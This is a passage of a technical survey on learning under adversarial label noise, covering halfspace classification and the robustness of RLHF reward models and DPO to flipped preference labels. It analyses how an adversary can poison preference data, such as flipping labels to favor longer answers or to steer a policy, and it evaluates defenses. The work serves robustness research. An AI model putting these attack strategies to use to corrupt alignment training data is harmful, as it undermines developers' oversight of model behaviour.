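The length r of w explains why √ε appears. False labels contribute a loss of order εr, which grows with r. Correctly labeled inputs within about 1/r of the boundary contribute a loss of order 1/r, which shrinks as r grows. The total is smallest when the two balance, at r ≈ 1/√ε, so the inputs in a strip of width √ε around the boundary strongly influence its direction.

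In Ji and colleagues' construction, the true boundary is the vertical axis, and the strip contains extra, correctly labeled inputs at the upper right and lower left. Tilting w upward reduces the loss because it raises the scores of the positive inputs at the upper right and lowers those of the negative inputs at the lower left. The minimizer therefore tilts by an angle of order √ε and misclassifies a similar share of the other inputs.

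The proven lower bound is √ε/(60π), which is larger than ε only if ε is below about 0.00003. The bound shows how the error scales as ε goes to zero, but not that logistic regression performs badly at a corruption rate of 1%.

If the density in every plane also changes smoothly with direction, the strip cannot be so lopsided, and the error of logistic regression is of order ε up to logarithmic factors. Gaussian inputs meet this condition because their density is the same in all directions.

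Minimizing a convex loss cannot give the smallest possible error. Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, proved that for Gaussian inputs the same pattern of false labels causes an error of at least order ε√log(1/ε) for every convex loss. The adversary flips labels far from the origin. A convex loss is at least as steep for a badly wrong answer as for a slightly wrong one, so a false label has more influence when its input is larger. The error of median regression has the same extra factor of √log(1/ε) when the adversary can choose which labels to corrupt. Heavier tails increase the error further. If the density falls off like the distance to the power −(2 + s), with s > 2, the error can be of order ε^(1−1/s), which approaches √ε as s approaches 2.

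### Non-convex and two-stage methods

A false label far from the boundary has little influence if the loss levels off. Diakonikolas and colleagues use the loss

1/(1 + e^(z/σ)),

where w has length 1 and σ here is a width chosen by the learner. The loss is close to 1 for a clear mistake and close to 0 for a clearly correct answer, so it is a smooth version of the mistake count. It is not convex, and a search by small steps could in principle stop at a bad point. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that for well-behaved inputs, including some with heavy tails, every stopping point is within a small angle of the best halfspace or of its exact opposite, which the learner can tell apart by counting mistakes. Stochastic gradient descent then reaches an error of O(ε) + ξ with about d/ξ⁴ examples.

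The width must be a sufficiently large multiple of ε. If it is much smaller, only inputs very close to the current boundary affect the next step, and the adversary may have falsified all of their labels. If it is much larger, the learner cannot locate the boundary precisely. Since ε is usually unknown, the learner has to try several widths. Another weakness of the theorem is that, for Gaussian inputs, the proof gives a constant in front of ε that exceeds a billion. The theorem therefore describes how the error scales but gives no useful bound at a realistic ε.

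Ji and colleagues get almost the same rate by solving two convex problems. The first is logistic regression, which gives a direction v within an angle of about √ε of the true direction. The second uses the perceptron loss max(0, −z), which is zero for every correct prediction, so correctly labeled inputs near the boundary can no longer tilt it. This loss has a trivial minimum at w = 0. Requiring w to have length at least 1 would exclude that minimum, but the constraint is not convex, so Ji and colleagues instead use the convex constraint ⟨w, v⟩ ≥ 1.

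The rough first answer v is good enough because its error has only a second-order effect. If v is off by an angle of √ε, a vector in the true direction must have length about 1 + ε/2 to satisfy the constraint. Its perceptron loss is of order ε, so the extra length adds about ε². A tilt by an angle φ adds about φ² to the loss, so an excess of ε² corresponds to an angle of about ε. The method needs about d/ξ² examples.

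| Method | Inputs | Error, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Well behaved, light tails | √ε, up to logarithms |
| Logistic regression | The same, with a density that varies smoothly with direction | ε, up to logarithms |
| Logistic regression, then perceptron | Well behaved, light tails | ε log(1/ε) + ξ |
| Gradient descent on the smoothed mistake count | Well behaved, heavier tails allowed | ε + ξ |

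All four rows assume that the true boundary passes through the origin. If it does not, one label may be much rarer than the other, and a few flips can mislabel most of the rare class. A constant-factor guarantee for arbitrary halfspaces was previously known for Gaussian inputs. In November 2026, *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* extended it to all log-concave inputs, with a polynomial-time algorithm that returns a halfspace.

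### Massart noise

In all of these results, the adversary can concentrate all its corruptions on a few inputs. Under Massart noise, by contrast, the label at x flips with probability ε(x), which may vary with the input but never exceeds a bound ε < 1/2. This is the binary counterpart of the adaptive adversary that corrupts regression labels at a fixed rate. Equivalently, the adversary controls a random share ε of the labels and may leave some of them correct. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) points out that varying rates are more realistic than a constant one, since human experts find some inputs harder to label than others.

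With unlimited computation and enough examples, a learner can make its error against the true classifier arbitrarily small under Massart noise. The correct label is the more common one at every input, so a classifier that disagrees with the true one at x is more likely to mismatch the observed label there, by at least 1 − 2ε. A learner within ξ of the best possible error against the observed labels therefore has an error of at most ξ/(1 − 2ε) against the true classifier. ERM gets within ξ using about V/ξ² examples.

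Efficient learning is much harder when the inputs can follow any distribution. Robert Sloan posed the problem in 1988, and three decades later nobody knew an efficient algorithm that guaranteed even 49% error with 1% Massart noise. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos gave the first one in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019). Its error is at most ε + ξ against the observed labels, and therefore at most 2ε + ξ against the true labels.

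The algorithm uses a convex loss that charges (1 − λ)|⟨w, x⟩| for a mistake and gives back λ|⟨w, x⟩| for a correct answer, with λ slightly above ε. If w disagrees with the observed label at x with probability e(x), the expected loss there is

(e(x) − λ) · |⟨w, x⟩|.

The true halfspace has e(x) ≤ ε everywhere, so its total loss is negative, and the minimizer's total loss must be negative too. But the minimizer can classify most inputs badly, because inputs far from its boundary have more weight. Suppose λ = 0.1, half of the inputs are at distance 1 from the boundary with an error rate of 5%, and the other half are at distance 0.1 with an error rate of 30%. The total loss is −0.025 + 0.01 = −0.015, but the overall error is 17.5%.

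A negative total does guarantee that the error rate is below λ among the inputs beyond some distance T from the boundary. If the rate were higher than λ for every T, the total over all distances would be positive. The algorithm therefore uses w only for inputs beyond T, fits a new vector to the rest, and repeats until few inputs are left. This produces a list of halfspaces with a rule for which one to apply, instead of a single halfspace. In the example, the algorithm would classify the far half with the first vector and refit on the near half.

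*Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler method that returns one halfspace. It assumes that all inputs have length at most 1 and lie at least a distance γ from the true boundary. Dividing the loss by |⟨w, x⟩| would leave e(x) − λ, the quantity of interest, but the weight 1/|⟨w, x⟩| can be arbitrarily large near the current boundary. The method therefore weights the gradient by 1/(|⟨w, x⟩| + γ) and updates w after each example, as the perceptron does. It needs about 1/(γ²ξ²) examples, the same number as the best known efficient methods for random flips. For γ = ξ = 0.1, that is 10,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the best earlier method that returns a halfspace needed 10 million.

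Both guarantees depend on the largest flip probability, not the average. Suppose labels flip with probability 0.4 on 1% of the inputs and never on the rest. Then only 0.4% of the labels are false, but the guaranteed error is still about 40%. Diakonikolas and Kane give strong evidence that fast algorithms cannot do much better for arbitrary inputs. No efficient SQ algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant multiple of ε, even if the average flip probability goes to zero as d grows. When ε is close to 1/2, that constant is close to 1.

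With Gaussian inputs, fast algorithms can come within ξ of the best error. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the known results. Polynomial time is enough if the boundary passes through the origin. For other halfspaces, the known algorithm takes time d^(O(log(1/ξ))), which matches a statistical query (SQ) lower bound. The paper's own algorithm also tests whether its assumptions hold, but its running time has a higher power of log(1/ξ) in the exponent. It either returns a classifier with a certificate that its error is close to the best possible or rejects the data, and it rarely rejects data that satisfy the assumptions.

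### Polynomial regression

For adversarial flips, a polynomial-time method that comes within a constant factor of ε may not be accurate enough. Adam Kalai, Adam Klivans, Yishay Mansour and Rocco Servedio found a way to come within ξ of the best halfspace's error in *Agnostically learning halfspaces* (2008). The learner takes three steps:

1. Replace each input x with the list of all products of its coordinates up to some degree ℓ.
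2. Fit a polynomial q to the labels by minimizing the average of |q(x) − y|, which is median regression on the new inputs.
3. Answer +1 where q(x) is above a threshold t and −1 elsewhere, with t chosen to make the fewest mistakes on the sample.

The method works if some polynomial p of degree ℓ is close to the best halfspace c, meaning that E|p(x) − c(x)| ≤ ξ. Let opt be the probability that c disagrees with the observed label. A disagreement makes |c(x) − y| equal to 2, so with unlimited data

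E|q(x) − y| ≤ E|p(x) − y| ≤ E|c(x) − y| + E|p(x) − c(x)| ≤ 2 · opt + ξ.

If the learner drew t uniformly at random between −1 and 1, it would misclassify x with probability at most |q(x) − y|/2. For example, if q(x) = 0.4 and y = 1, it misclassifies x only when t is above 0.4, which has probability 0.3. The average error over all thresholds is therefore at most opt + ξ/2, and the best threshold's error is no higher than this average.

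The second step is a linear program whose size grows quickly with the degree of the polynomial. A polynomial of degree ℓ in d variables has C(d + ℓ, ℓ) coefficients, the number of ways to choose ℓ items from d + ℓ. For fixed ℓ and large d, this is about d^ℓ/ℓ!. With d = 100, there are 5,151 coefficients at degree 2, about 4.6 million at degree 4 and about 47 trillion at degree 10. The learner needs at least that many examples to determine the coefficients, so both the data and the running time grow exponentially with the degree.

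The learner isn't given the direction v perpendicular to the boundary, so its polynomial has to allow every product of coordinates. With v, it could use a polynomial in the single variable ⟨v, x⟩, which has only ℓ + 1 coefficients.

The degree must be high because a halfspace jumps at its boundary while a polynomial changes gradually. For Gaussian inputs, the average gap between a halfspace and the best polynomial of degree ℓ shrinks like 1/√ℓ. A gap of ξ therefore requires a degree of order 1/ξ², and the running time is about d^(1/ξ²), ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. The SQ lower bounds for Gaussian inputs show that some growth of this kind is unavoidable for this goal.

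### Reaching ε + ξ against the true labels

Polynomial regression has the same weakness as ERM. Its error against the corrupted labels is within ξ of the best, but its error against the true classifier can still be about 2ε. Klivans and colleagues removed this factor of two for a nasty adversary, who may replace a fraction ε of the examples, including their inputs. Their learner, like Blanc's, outputs a randomized hypothesis with error ε + ξ. It needs no oracle if low-degree polynomials approximate the class well. Earlier efficient algorithms had an error of at least 2ε, even for a single halfspace with Gaussian inputs.

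As in Blanc's method for a known input distribution, the learner compares the training examples with clean, unlabeled inputs to compute a lower bound on how much corruption there must be if a candidate c is the true classifier. This bound is the certificate for c. Suppose a region contains 10% of the clean inputs but 16% of the training examples, and c contradicts 3% of the training labels, all outside the region. In a clean sample labeled by c, about 10% of the examples would lie in the region or contradict c. In the training sample, 19% do, so if c is the true classifier, the adversary must have corrupted at least about 9% of the examples.

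Without clean inputs, the 3ε/2 limit for nasty noise would apply. If the adversary corrupts only labels, the inputs are already clean. Otherwise the learner needs a trusted source of clean inputs, and the theorem for polynomials requires at least as many of them as labeled examples.

The learner needs a hypothesis whose error against each candidate is at most that candidate's certificate. Klivans and colleagues replace Blanc's brute-force search for one with online optimization, in which an algorithm makes a sequence of decisions and learns the reward function only after each one. They first do this with an ERM oracle. In round t, the algorithm holds a weighted collection of candidates, and the learner forms a hypothesis h_t from their majority vote. Each candidate c then receives the score

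(error of h_t against c) − (certificate for c).

The algorithm shifts weight toward candidates with high scores, and the next round begins.

Blanc's analysis implies that the weighted average score is at most about ξ in every round. Low-regret online algorithms guarantee that, over many rounds, no fixed candidate has an average score much higher than the algorithm's own average. This holds for the true classifier c* too, although the learner never identifies c*. The average error of h₁, h₂, … against c* is therefore at most the average certificate for c*, plus a small term. That certificate is at most ε, apart from sampling error. The final hypothesis picks a round t at random and predicts as h_t does, so its error is at most ε + ξ.

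The two-classifier example from the previous section shows how the coin flip arises. The candidates disagree only on one input, x\*, which has probability 0.2. Half of the labels at x\* are false, and both candidates have a certificate of 0.1. When h_t answers +1 at x\*, the candidate that answers −1 has a score of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the other has a score of 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. Weight moves to the candidate that answers −1 until the vote changes, and then it moves back. Over many rounds, h_t answers +1 about half the time.

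The algorithm calls the oracle once per round. As stated, it runs for (300/ξ)⁴ rounds, or 81 trillion at ξ = 0.1, and for halfspaces each call must solve a problem that is NP-hard in the worst case.

The version without an oracle replaces the weighted vote with a polynomial q_t of degree ℓ and uses its sign as h_t. The score is linear in the candidate's values, so the learner can compute it for polynomials as well as classifiers. The learner updates the coefficients of q_t by gradient steps. The regret guarantee then applies to a polynomial q* close to c*.

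Because q* is close to c* only on clean inputs, the adversary can distort the certificate by inserting inputs where q* is enormous. Before each update, the learner looks for a low-degree polynomial that is close to zero on average over the clean inputs but not over the training examples. It removes the training examples where this polynomial exceeds a cutoff, chosen so that examples above it are more than twice as common in the training set as among the clean inputs. Apart from a small initial loss, each removal discards at least as many corrupted examples as clean ones, so the learner can filter again in every round. The clean inputs must satisfy a form of hypercontractivity, so that low-degree polynomials rarely take extreme values on them.

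An earlier version of the proof needed a stronger kind of approximation, with one polynomial above the classifier and another below it. Klivans and colleagues had the idea of reweighting the filter in each round, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the proof that this makes the stronger approximation unnecessary.

For a halfspace and Gaussian inputs, the running time is d^(Õ(1/ξ²)), where Õ hides constants and logarithms. This is polynomial in d for any fixed ξ, but at ξ = 0.1 the exponent is of order 100. A polynomial of degree 100 has about 47 trillion coefficients when d = 10 and about 10⁵⁹ when d = 100. The constants in the proof make the degree far higher, about 3.4 billion for a halfspace through the origin. A polynomial of that degree has more than 10¹⁸ coefficients even when d = 2.

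An excess error of 0.1 is also too large to be of much use. At ε = 0.1, it guarantees an error of at most 0.2, which is no better than the 2ε that ERM approaches with enough data. Improving on 2ε requires ξ < ε, and halving ξ to 0.05 raises the exponent to about 400. The SQ lower bounds suggest that this growth is unavoidable for coming within ξ of the best error against the observed labels, but they do not directly rule out a faster way to reach ε + ξ against the true labels.

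## Preference comparisons with flipped labels: estimators and guarantees

Chatbot developers often train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator compares two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score, and then trains the chatbot to write answers with high scores. A label is flipped if it names the answer that an honest annotator rejected.

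The usual assumption about honest annotators is the Bradley-Terry model. If the rewards of two answers differ by t, the annotator picks the answer with the higher reward with probability

p(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

This is 50% at t = 0, 73% at t = 1 and 98.2% at t = 4. Honest labels are therefore random, and how often annotators agree shows how far apart two rewards are. The learner picks the rewards that make the observed choices most probable, which means minimizing the average of

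ℓ(t) = ln(1 + e^(−t)),

where t is now the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one.

Suppose that a fixed list φ of d features describes each prompt-answer pair, and that the reward is linear, ⟨β, φ⟩. The features might be the output of a language model's second-to-last layer, with only the last layer trained. The reward difference is then ⟨β, v⟩, where v is the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. The loss is the logistic regression loss from the previous section, with v as the input and no intercept, because adding the same amount to the rewards of all answers to a prompt changes no comparison.

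Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the chatbot with the same loss but no separate reward model. RLHF usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty, of strength T, for moving away from the starting model. The best model under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(reward/T). The reward therefore equals T · ln(new probability/starting probability), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt and cancels in every comparison. DPO puts this expression into ℓ and adjusts the new probabilities directly. If the logarithms of these probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt, DPO is also logistic regression on v.

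### The effect of a flip

A flip turns v into −v and changes the loss from ℓ(t) to ℓ(−t). The difference is t = ⟨β, v⟩, so the flip changes the gradient of that example's loss by exactly v, whatever β is. In DPO the change is T · v. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) bases a defense on this fact, because it gives the possible damage from each comparison before training starts.

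If an adversary flips a share ε of the labels, the average gradient moves by at most ε · max‖v‖. The curvature of the loss determines how far the estimate moves as a result. At the new estimate, the gradient of the unflipped loss has length at most ε · max‖v‖. If that gradient grows by at least μ per unit of distance from the old estimate, the two estimates are at most

ε · max‖v‖/μ

apart. This is the balance of forces that limits the error of median regression, but with a curvature that depends on the rewards themselves. Along a direction u, one comparison contributes p(t)(1 − p(t)) · ⟨u, v⟩². The factor p(t)(1 − p(t)) is 0.25 at t = 0 but only about 0.018 at t = 4, which makes the bound about 14 times as large. At t = 6 the bound is about 101 times as large as at t = 0.

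The estimate really is this sensitive when the reward difference is large. Suppose all comparisons are between two kinds of answer whose rewards differ by 4. If an adversary flips 1% of the labels against the better kind, its share of wins drops from 98.2% to 97.2% and the estimated difference drops from 4 to 3.55. Flipping 1% in its favor raises the estimate to 4.82. Flipping 1.8% in its favor makes the better kind win every time, and the estimate becomes infinite. At a true difference of 1, flipping 1% of the labels moves the estimate by only 0.05. No other estimator can avoid the problem, because true differences of 3.55 and 4.82 can both produce data with 98.2% wins after an adversary flips 1% of the labels.

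The guarantees in this section therefore assume that rewards are bounded. They also usually use the curvature at the largest allowed reward difference for every comparison, which is pessimistic if most comparisons are close.

### Random flips at a known rate

Some flips are unrelated to the content of the answers, as when each label flips independently with a known probability ρ < 1/2. (ε is still the share that an adversary controls.) Fitting the usual loss to these labels underestimates large differences. At ρ = 0.1, if the true difference is 4, the better answer wins 88.6% of the recorded comparisons instead of 98.2%, and the estimated difference is about 2.05.

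Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace ℓ with

[(1 − ρ)ℓ(t) − ρℓ(−t)]/(1 − 2ρ).

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the original label. With probability 1 − ρ the label is intact, and with probability ρ the roles of t and −t are swapped. The terms in ℓ(−t) cancel, and ℓ(t) is left with the weight ((1 − ρ)² − ρ²)/(1 − 2ρ) = 1. Because ℓ(−t) = ℓ(t) + t, the corrected loss is also equal to

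ℓ(t) − ρt/(1 − 2ρ).

The correction is thus a small bonus for confidence, which offsets the timidity that random flips cause. The loss stays convex.

For linear rewards and features that vary in every direction, this method's error is of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ρ), so it goes to zero as data accumulate. Matching the accuracy of clean data takes about 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many comparisons, or 1.6 times at ρ = 0.1 and 25 times at ρ = 0.4. The learner rarely knows ρ, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation.

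A popular alternative, label smoothing, uses the loss (1 − ρ)ℓ(t) + ρℓ(−t). The second term has the opposite sign to the one in the corrected loss, so smoothing shrinks the estimates even further toward zero. In the example with a true difference of 4 and ρ = 0.1, it gives an estimate of 1.44, compared with 2.05 for the uncorrected loss. Smoothing may still help against overfitting, but it does not correct for flipped labels.

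The learner can also maximize the exact probability of the observed labels, which is (1 − ρ)p(t) + ρp(−t) for each comparison. This method is consistent too, because its average loss is smallest at the true rewards, even though that loss differs from the clean loss. Chowdhury and colleagues reject the method as biased because of this difference, but its real disadvantage is that the loss is not convex.

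### Why the correction fails against an adversary

The corrected loss works because, for a given comparison, the label is equally likely to be flipped whichever answer was honestly preferred. An adversary can instead flip labels only where this favors, for example, the longer answer, and a single flip rate ρ can't describe that corruption.

The correction can even make an attack worse. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, study data with both random and adversarial flips. A program adds the random flips to protect annotators' privacy, reversing each answer with a known probability ρ before anyone sees it. The learner then uses a corrected loss equivalent to that of Chowdhury and colleagues.

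The damage an adversary can do depends on whether it changes labels before or after the privacy step. Under the corrected loss, changing an observed label shifts the gradient by v/(1 − 2ρ) instead of v, and an adversary who acts after the privacy step gets this full increase. If the adversary acts first, the privacy step flips some of the false labels back, which multiplies their average effect by 1 − 2ρ and exactly cancels the increase. A late attack does about 2.2 times as much damage as an early one at ρ = 0.27, a moderate privacy level, and five times as much at ρ = 0.4.

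### What ordinary logistic regression guarantees

Without the privacy step, the method of Zhou and colleagues is just maximum likelihood with a limit on the length of β. Their adversary may inspect all the data and then set any εn labels. Assume that every v has length at most 1, and let c be the smallest value of p(t)(1 − p(t)) that the bounded rewards allow. Let s be the smallest mean of ⟨u, v⟩² over all directions u of length 1, so that a large s means the comparisons cover every direction well. With high probability, the corruption adds at most a constant times

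ε/(cs)

to the error ‖β̂ − β‖. The rest of the error shrinks like 1/√n. A policy that always gives the answer with the highest estimated reward loses at most 2‖β̂ − β‖ of expected reward compared with the best policy. The best earlier bound for corrupted logistic regression was of order ε log(1/ε) and came from a more complicated method.

The constants can be large. The mean squares of ⟨u, v⟩ in d perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so s is at most 1/d. With 100 features, reward differences of up to 4, and one flip per 1,000 labels, ε/(cs) is at least 5.7. A vector β of length 4 can already produce differences of 4, so the bound is uninformative here.

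Even if the comparisons do not cover every direction, the root-mean-square error of the same estimator's reward differences is at most of order √ε/c. Let h = β̂ − β. The flips change the slope of the loss along h by at most the sum of |⟨h, v⟩| over the flipped comparisons, divided by n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √ε times the root-mean-square size of ⟨h, v⟩ over all comparisons. Between β and β̂, the curvature of the loss raises the slope along h by at least c times the square of that size. Comparing the two bounds and dividing by c times the root-mean-square size gives √ε/c.

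The linear dependence of these rates on ε cannot be improved, even if the data cover every direction. Suppose half of all comparisons are between two answers of equal quality that differ only in length. Either 60% or 40% of honest annotators choose the longer answer, so the true coefficient for length is either 0.405 or −0.405. An adversary can make the split exactly 50–50 in both cases by flipping a tenth of these labels, or 5% of the total. Every estimator then has an error of at least 0.405 in one of the two cases. Logistic regression returns 0, which is the best possible answer, and the bound ε · max‖v‖/μ is about 0.42.

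The rate √ε is also the best possible for reward differences when coverage is poor, because the adversary can falsify all the evidence about a feature that differs in only a fraction ε of the comparisons. The same is true in regression with arbitrary inputs.

The best possible rate for the quality of the resulting policy is unknown. Zhou and colleagues prove an upper bound of order √ε when the data cover only the answers of a good policy, while the lower bound they cite is of order ε. A rare feature may hardly affect the policy's average reward, so the true rate could be better than √ε. Their RLHF method needs only this weaker coverage because it evaluates each policy under the worst rewards that are still plausible. DPO has no such safeguard, and its guarantee requires data that cover every policy the model could represent.

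*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), an earlier work on the same question, allows the adversary to change the answers as well as the labels. It uses trimmed maximum likelihood, which searches for the (1 − ε)n comparisons and the β that fit each other best. According to Zhou and colleagues, the paper's published bound is missing a factor of 1/c because of an error in the proof.

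Trimming by fit biases the estimate when honest labels are random. At a true difference of 1, 27% of honest labels favor the worse answer. If no labels are false but the learner discards the worst-fitting 10%, all the discarded labels come from this group, and the estimated difference rises from 1 to 1.46.

### An extra variable for each comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, adapt the outlier variables of Huber regression to preferences. They add an unknown δᵢ to the reward difference tᵢ of each comparison and minimize

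Σ [ℓ(tᵢ + δᵢ) + λ|δᵢ|]

over the rewards and all the δᵢ. A positive δᵢ makes a surprising label look less surprising, at a price of λ per unit. For fixed rewards, the best choice is

δᵢ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − tᵢ, 0).

At λ = 0.5, for instance, δᵢ is zero when the model agrees with the label and exactly cancels the disagreement otherwise.

As in the regression case, the extra variables can be eliminated by algebra, which leaves the logistic loss with its slope capped at λ. The ordinary logistic loss already limits the slope to 1, so the benefit is only a constant factor. At λ = 0.5, a label that the model strongly contradicts has half its usual influence, even if it is honest. With no false labels, the method would estimate a true difference of 4 as 4.68, because it treats as errors some of the 1.8% of honest labels that favor the lower-scoring option.

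Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound for a table of rewards with one entry for each combination of prompt and answer. If at most εn comparisons have a perturbation, the mean squared error in the reward differences is of order

(1/c²) · (ε + N/n),

where N is the number of entries and c also depends on the largest perturbation. The perturbations must be bounded, which excludes an annotator who always picks the worse answer. The error vanishes only if the number of outliers grows more slowly than n.

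The theorem sets the penalty to a value that corresponds to λ = 1 above. The logistic loss never falls by as much as 1 per unit of δᵢ, so every δᵢ is zero and the estimator is ordinary maximum likelihood. The theorem therefore does not show that the outlier variables give an advantage, or that the method can identify outliers, although Bukharin and colleagues say it can. Their bound agrees with the √ε/c of Zhou and colleagues, who analyzed maximum likelihood directly.

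### The limit on detecting flips

Recognizing individual flips is hard even for a learner who knows the true rewards. Suppose two answers differ by t > 0 and a single label favors the worse one. Either an honest annotator made an unlikely choice, which happens with probability 1 − p(t), or someone flipped the more likely choice. If flipped and honest labels are equally common, the best rule is to call every such label flipped and every other label honest. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that this rule is wrong with probability

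1/(1 + e^t).

That is 27% at t = 1 and 1.8% at t = 4.

Flips are usually rarer than honest labels, so a single label is even weaker evidence of a flip. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a label that favors the worse answer at t = 1 has only a 23% chance of having been flipped. This chance exceeds one half only when e^t > 9, or t > 2.2. On closer comparisons, reversing the labels that favor the worse answer would introduce more errors than it removes.

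To find every flip among n comparisons, a learner needs the two answers in each comparison to differ by about ln n (9.2 for n = 10,000), because at that difference an honest annotator picks the worse answer about once in n comparisons. Luo and colleagues prove that differences slightly larger than ln n are enough. They also prove that if flipped and honest labels are equally common and a constant share of the comparisons have differences below some fixed value, every method's chance of finding the exact set of flips goes to zero as n grows.

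Learning can be accurate even when flips can't be recognized. For example, the corrected loss handles random flips without identifying any of them. But an adversary can exploit the limit, because the damage from a flip depends on v and not on t. In the example with answers of equal quality, every flip is on a comparison with a reward difference of at most 0.405. Together these flips change the learned value of length, but no individual label looks suspicious, so a method that looks for implausible labels gives no protection against this attack.

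### Reliability weights

Luo and colleagues designed a method for cases where flips are easier to recognize. They give each comparison a reliability weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and model the probability of the observed label as

wᵢ · p(tᵢ) + (1 − wᵢ) · p(−tᵢ).

At wᵢ = 1 this is ordinary DPO. At wᵢ = 1/2 the comparison has no influence, and at wᵢ = 0 it counts as if the annotator had chosen the other answer. The estimator minimizes the negative logarithm of these probabilities plus a penalty on −ln wᵢ. The penalty is steep near wᵢ = 1, so most comparisons keep wᵢ = 1 exactly. It then levels off, so even a complete reversal receives a finite penalty.

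The algorithm starts from an ordinary DPO fit, then alternates between updating each comparison's weight by a formula and refitting the model. Before each weight update, it divides the reward differences by a robust estimate of their spread, because they would otherwise grow during training and lead the method to discount more and more labels. With one tested setting, a comparison loses weight if the model's reward difference contradicts its label by more than 1 unit of spread, and the method reverses the comparison beyond about 1.9 units.

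*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) presents another method of this kind, which starts from an estimated probability that each comparison's label was flipped. A comparison has no influence when this probability is 0.5, and its gradient can change direction when it is higher. The detection limit applies here too, since one label seldom justifies such a high estimate on a close comparison.

Luo and colleagues prove that their method recovers the direction of β as n grows, even if a fixed share of labels is flipped and the flips depend on the features. This result is consistent with the 50–50 example because the theorem makes two assumptions that exclude it. First, the typical reward difference must grow faster than ln n, so that uncorrupted labels become almost deterministic. Second, the starting fit must already point in nearly the right direction. Ordinary DPO provides such a start when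 flips are unrelated to the features and the features are distributed symmetrically, but it can fail to when flips depend on the features, so the theorem assumes much of what a guarantee against an adversary would have to prove.

The theorem covers a fixed number of rounds and does not show that more rounds improve the direction. It applies to linear rewards and does not cover the settings Luo and colleagues used for language models.

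In their simulations with linear rewards, the accuracy of the estimates depended on how well the method detected flips. With random flips at rates of 10% to 40%, the reliability weights reduced the relative error in β from 0.632 for DPO to 0.381. The average angle between the estimated and true β hardly changed, from 0.383 to 0.378, and remained well above the 0.150 obtained when all labels were correct. Most of the gain was thus in the scale of the rewards, which random flips shrink. When flips occurred only on comparisons with a difference of at least 3.5, the method detected 95% of them and wrongly treated 0.8% of the unflipped labels as unreliable. The weights then reduced the angle from 0.150 to 0.092, close to the 0.078 obtained with correct labels.

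When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on labels that included random flips, the same method found about 30% of the flipped labels and wrongly flagged 11–13% of the unflipped ones.

### Trimming by feature difference

If an adversary can make at most K flips, Yang and colleagues remove the K comparisons with the largest ‖v‖ and train on the rest, without trying to identify the flips. Flipping a label does not change ‖v‖, so flips cannot affect which comparisons the method removes.

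Let δ be the largest ‖v‖ that remains. The adversary can then shift the average gradient by at most

Kδ/(n − K),

multiplied by T for DPO. Training on a subset may also change the answer when no labels are false, and the full bound adds this clean bias before dividing by the curvature.

Yang and colleagues give a general upper bound on the clean bias, but the bound is never smaller than the worst gradient shift the adversary could cause in ordinary DPO, so it isn't enough to prove that trimming helps. Trimming has a provable advantage only if the removed comparisons would have shifted the fit in nearly the same direction as those that were kept.

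Trimming also discards information. Suppose there is one feature, 100 comparisons have |v| = 1, another 900 have |v| = 0.2, and K = 100. Removing the comparisons with |v| = 1 reduces the largest possible gradient shift from 0.1 to 0.022. But it also reduces the mean of v², which determines the curvature, from 0.136 to 0.04. The largest shift in the estimate, apart from the logistic factor, therefore falls only from 0.74 to 0.56, and any bias on clean data adds to this. In regression with a fixed corruption rate at every input, the best estimator keeps only the large inputs. Removing the comparisons with large |v| makes sense here because the adversary can use all its flips on them.

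In an experiment with linear rewards and 160,000 comparisons, trimming helped much more against one attack than another. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy that DPO learns from clean labels. When they flipped the comparisons with the largest ‖v‖, trimming reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. When they instead chose flips to steer the model toward a target policy, trimming reduced it only from 0.130 to 0.118. Both cases used the same extra penalty on large parameter changes.

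A softer version lowers the weight of the comparisons with the largest ‖v‖ instead of removing them. It loses less information, but the attack affects the estimate more. Both guarantees require K to be at least the true number of flips, and setting K too high reduces accuracy.

### Flips during online learning

A system may also collect comparisons while in use and improve its policy after each one. The usual measure of performance is regret, the total reward lost over n rounds compared with the best policy. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) bounds the regret when an adversary sees each honest label and may flip up to C of them in total.

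In each round, the system carries out a sequence of actions, and an annotator compares it with a fixed reference sequence. Rewards are linear in d known features, and the learner knows C. The aim is a high average reward among the worst share q of outcomes, so q = 1 means the ordinary average. When the learner knows how actions affect the environment, the regret is at most of order

(d/c)√(n/q) + dC/(cq),

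ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. As before, c is the smallest slope of the function p.

The regret due to corruption grows linearly with the number of flips. Per round it is of order dε/(cq), with ε = C/n, so the average regret goes to zero if C grows more slowly than n. Ignoring constants, flips become the main source of regret once C exceeds √(nq). With 10,000 rounds, that threshold is 100 flips for q = 1 and about 32 for q = 0.1. Flips do more damage when q is small because an error on a rare bad outcome can count up to 1/q times as much.

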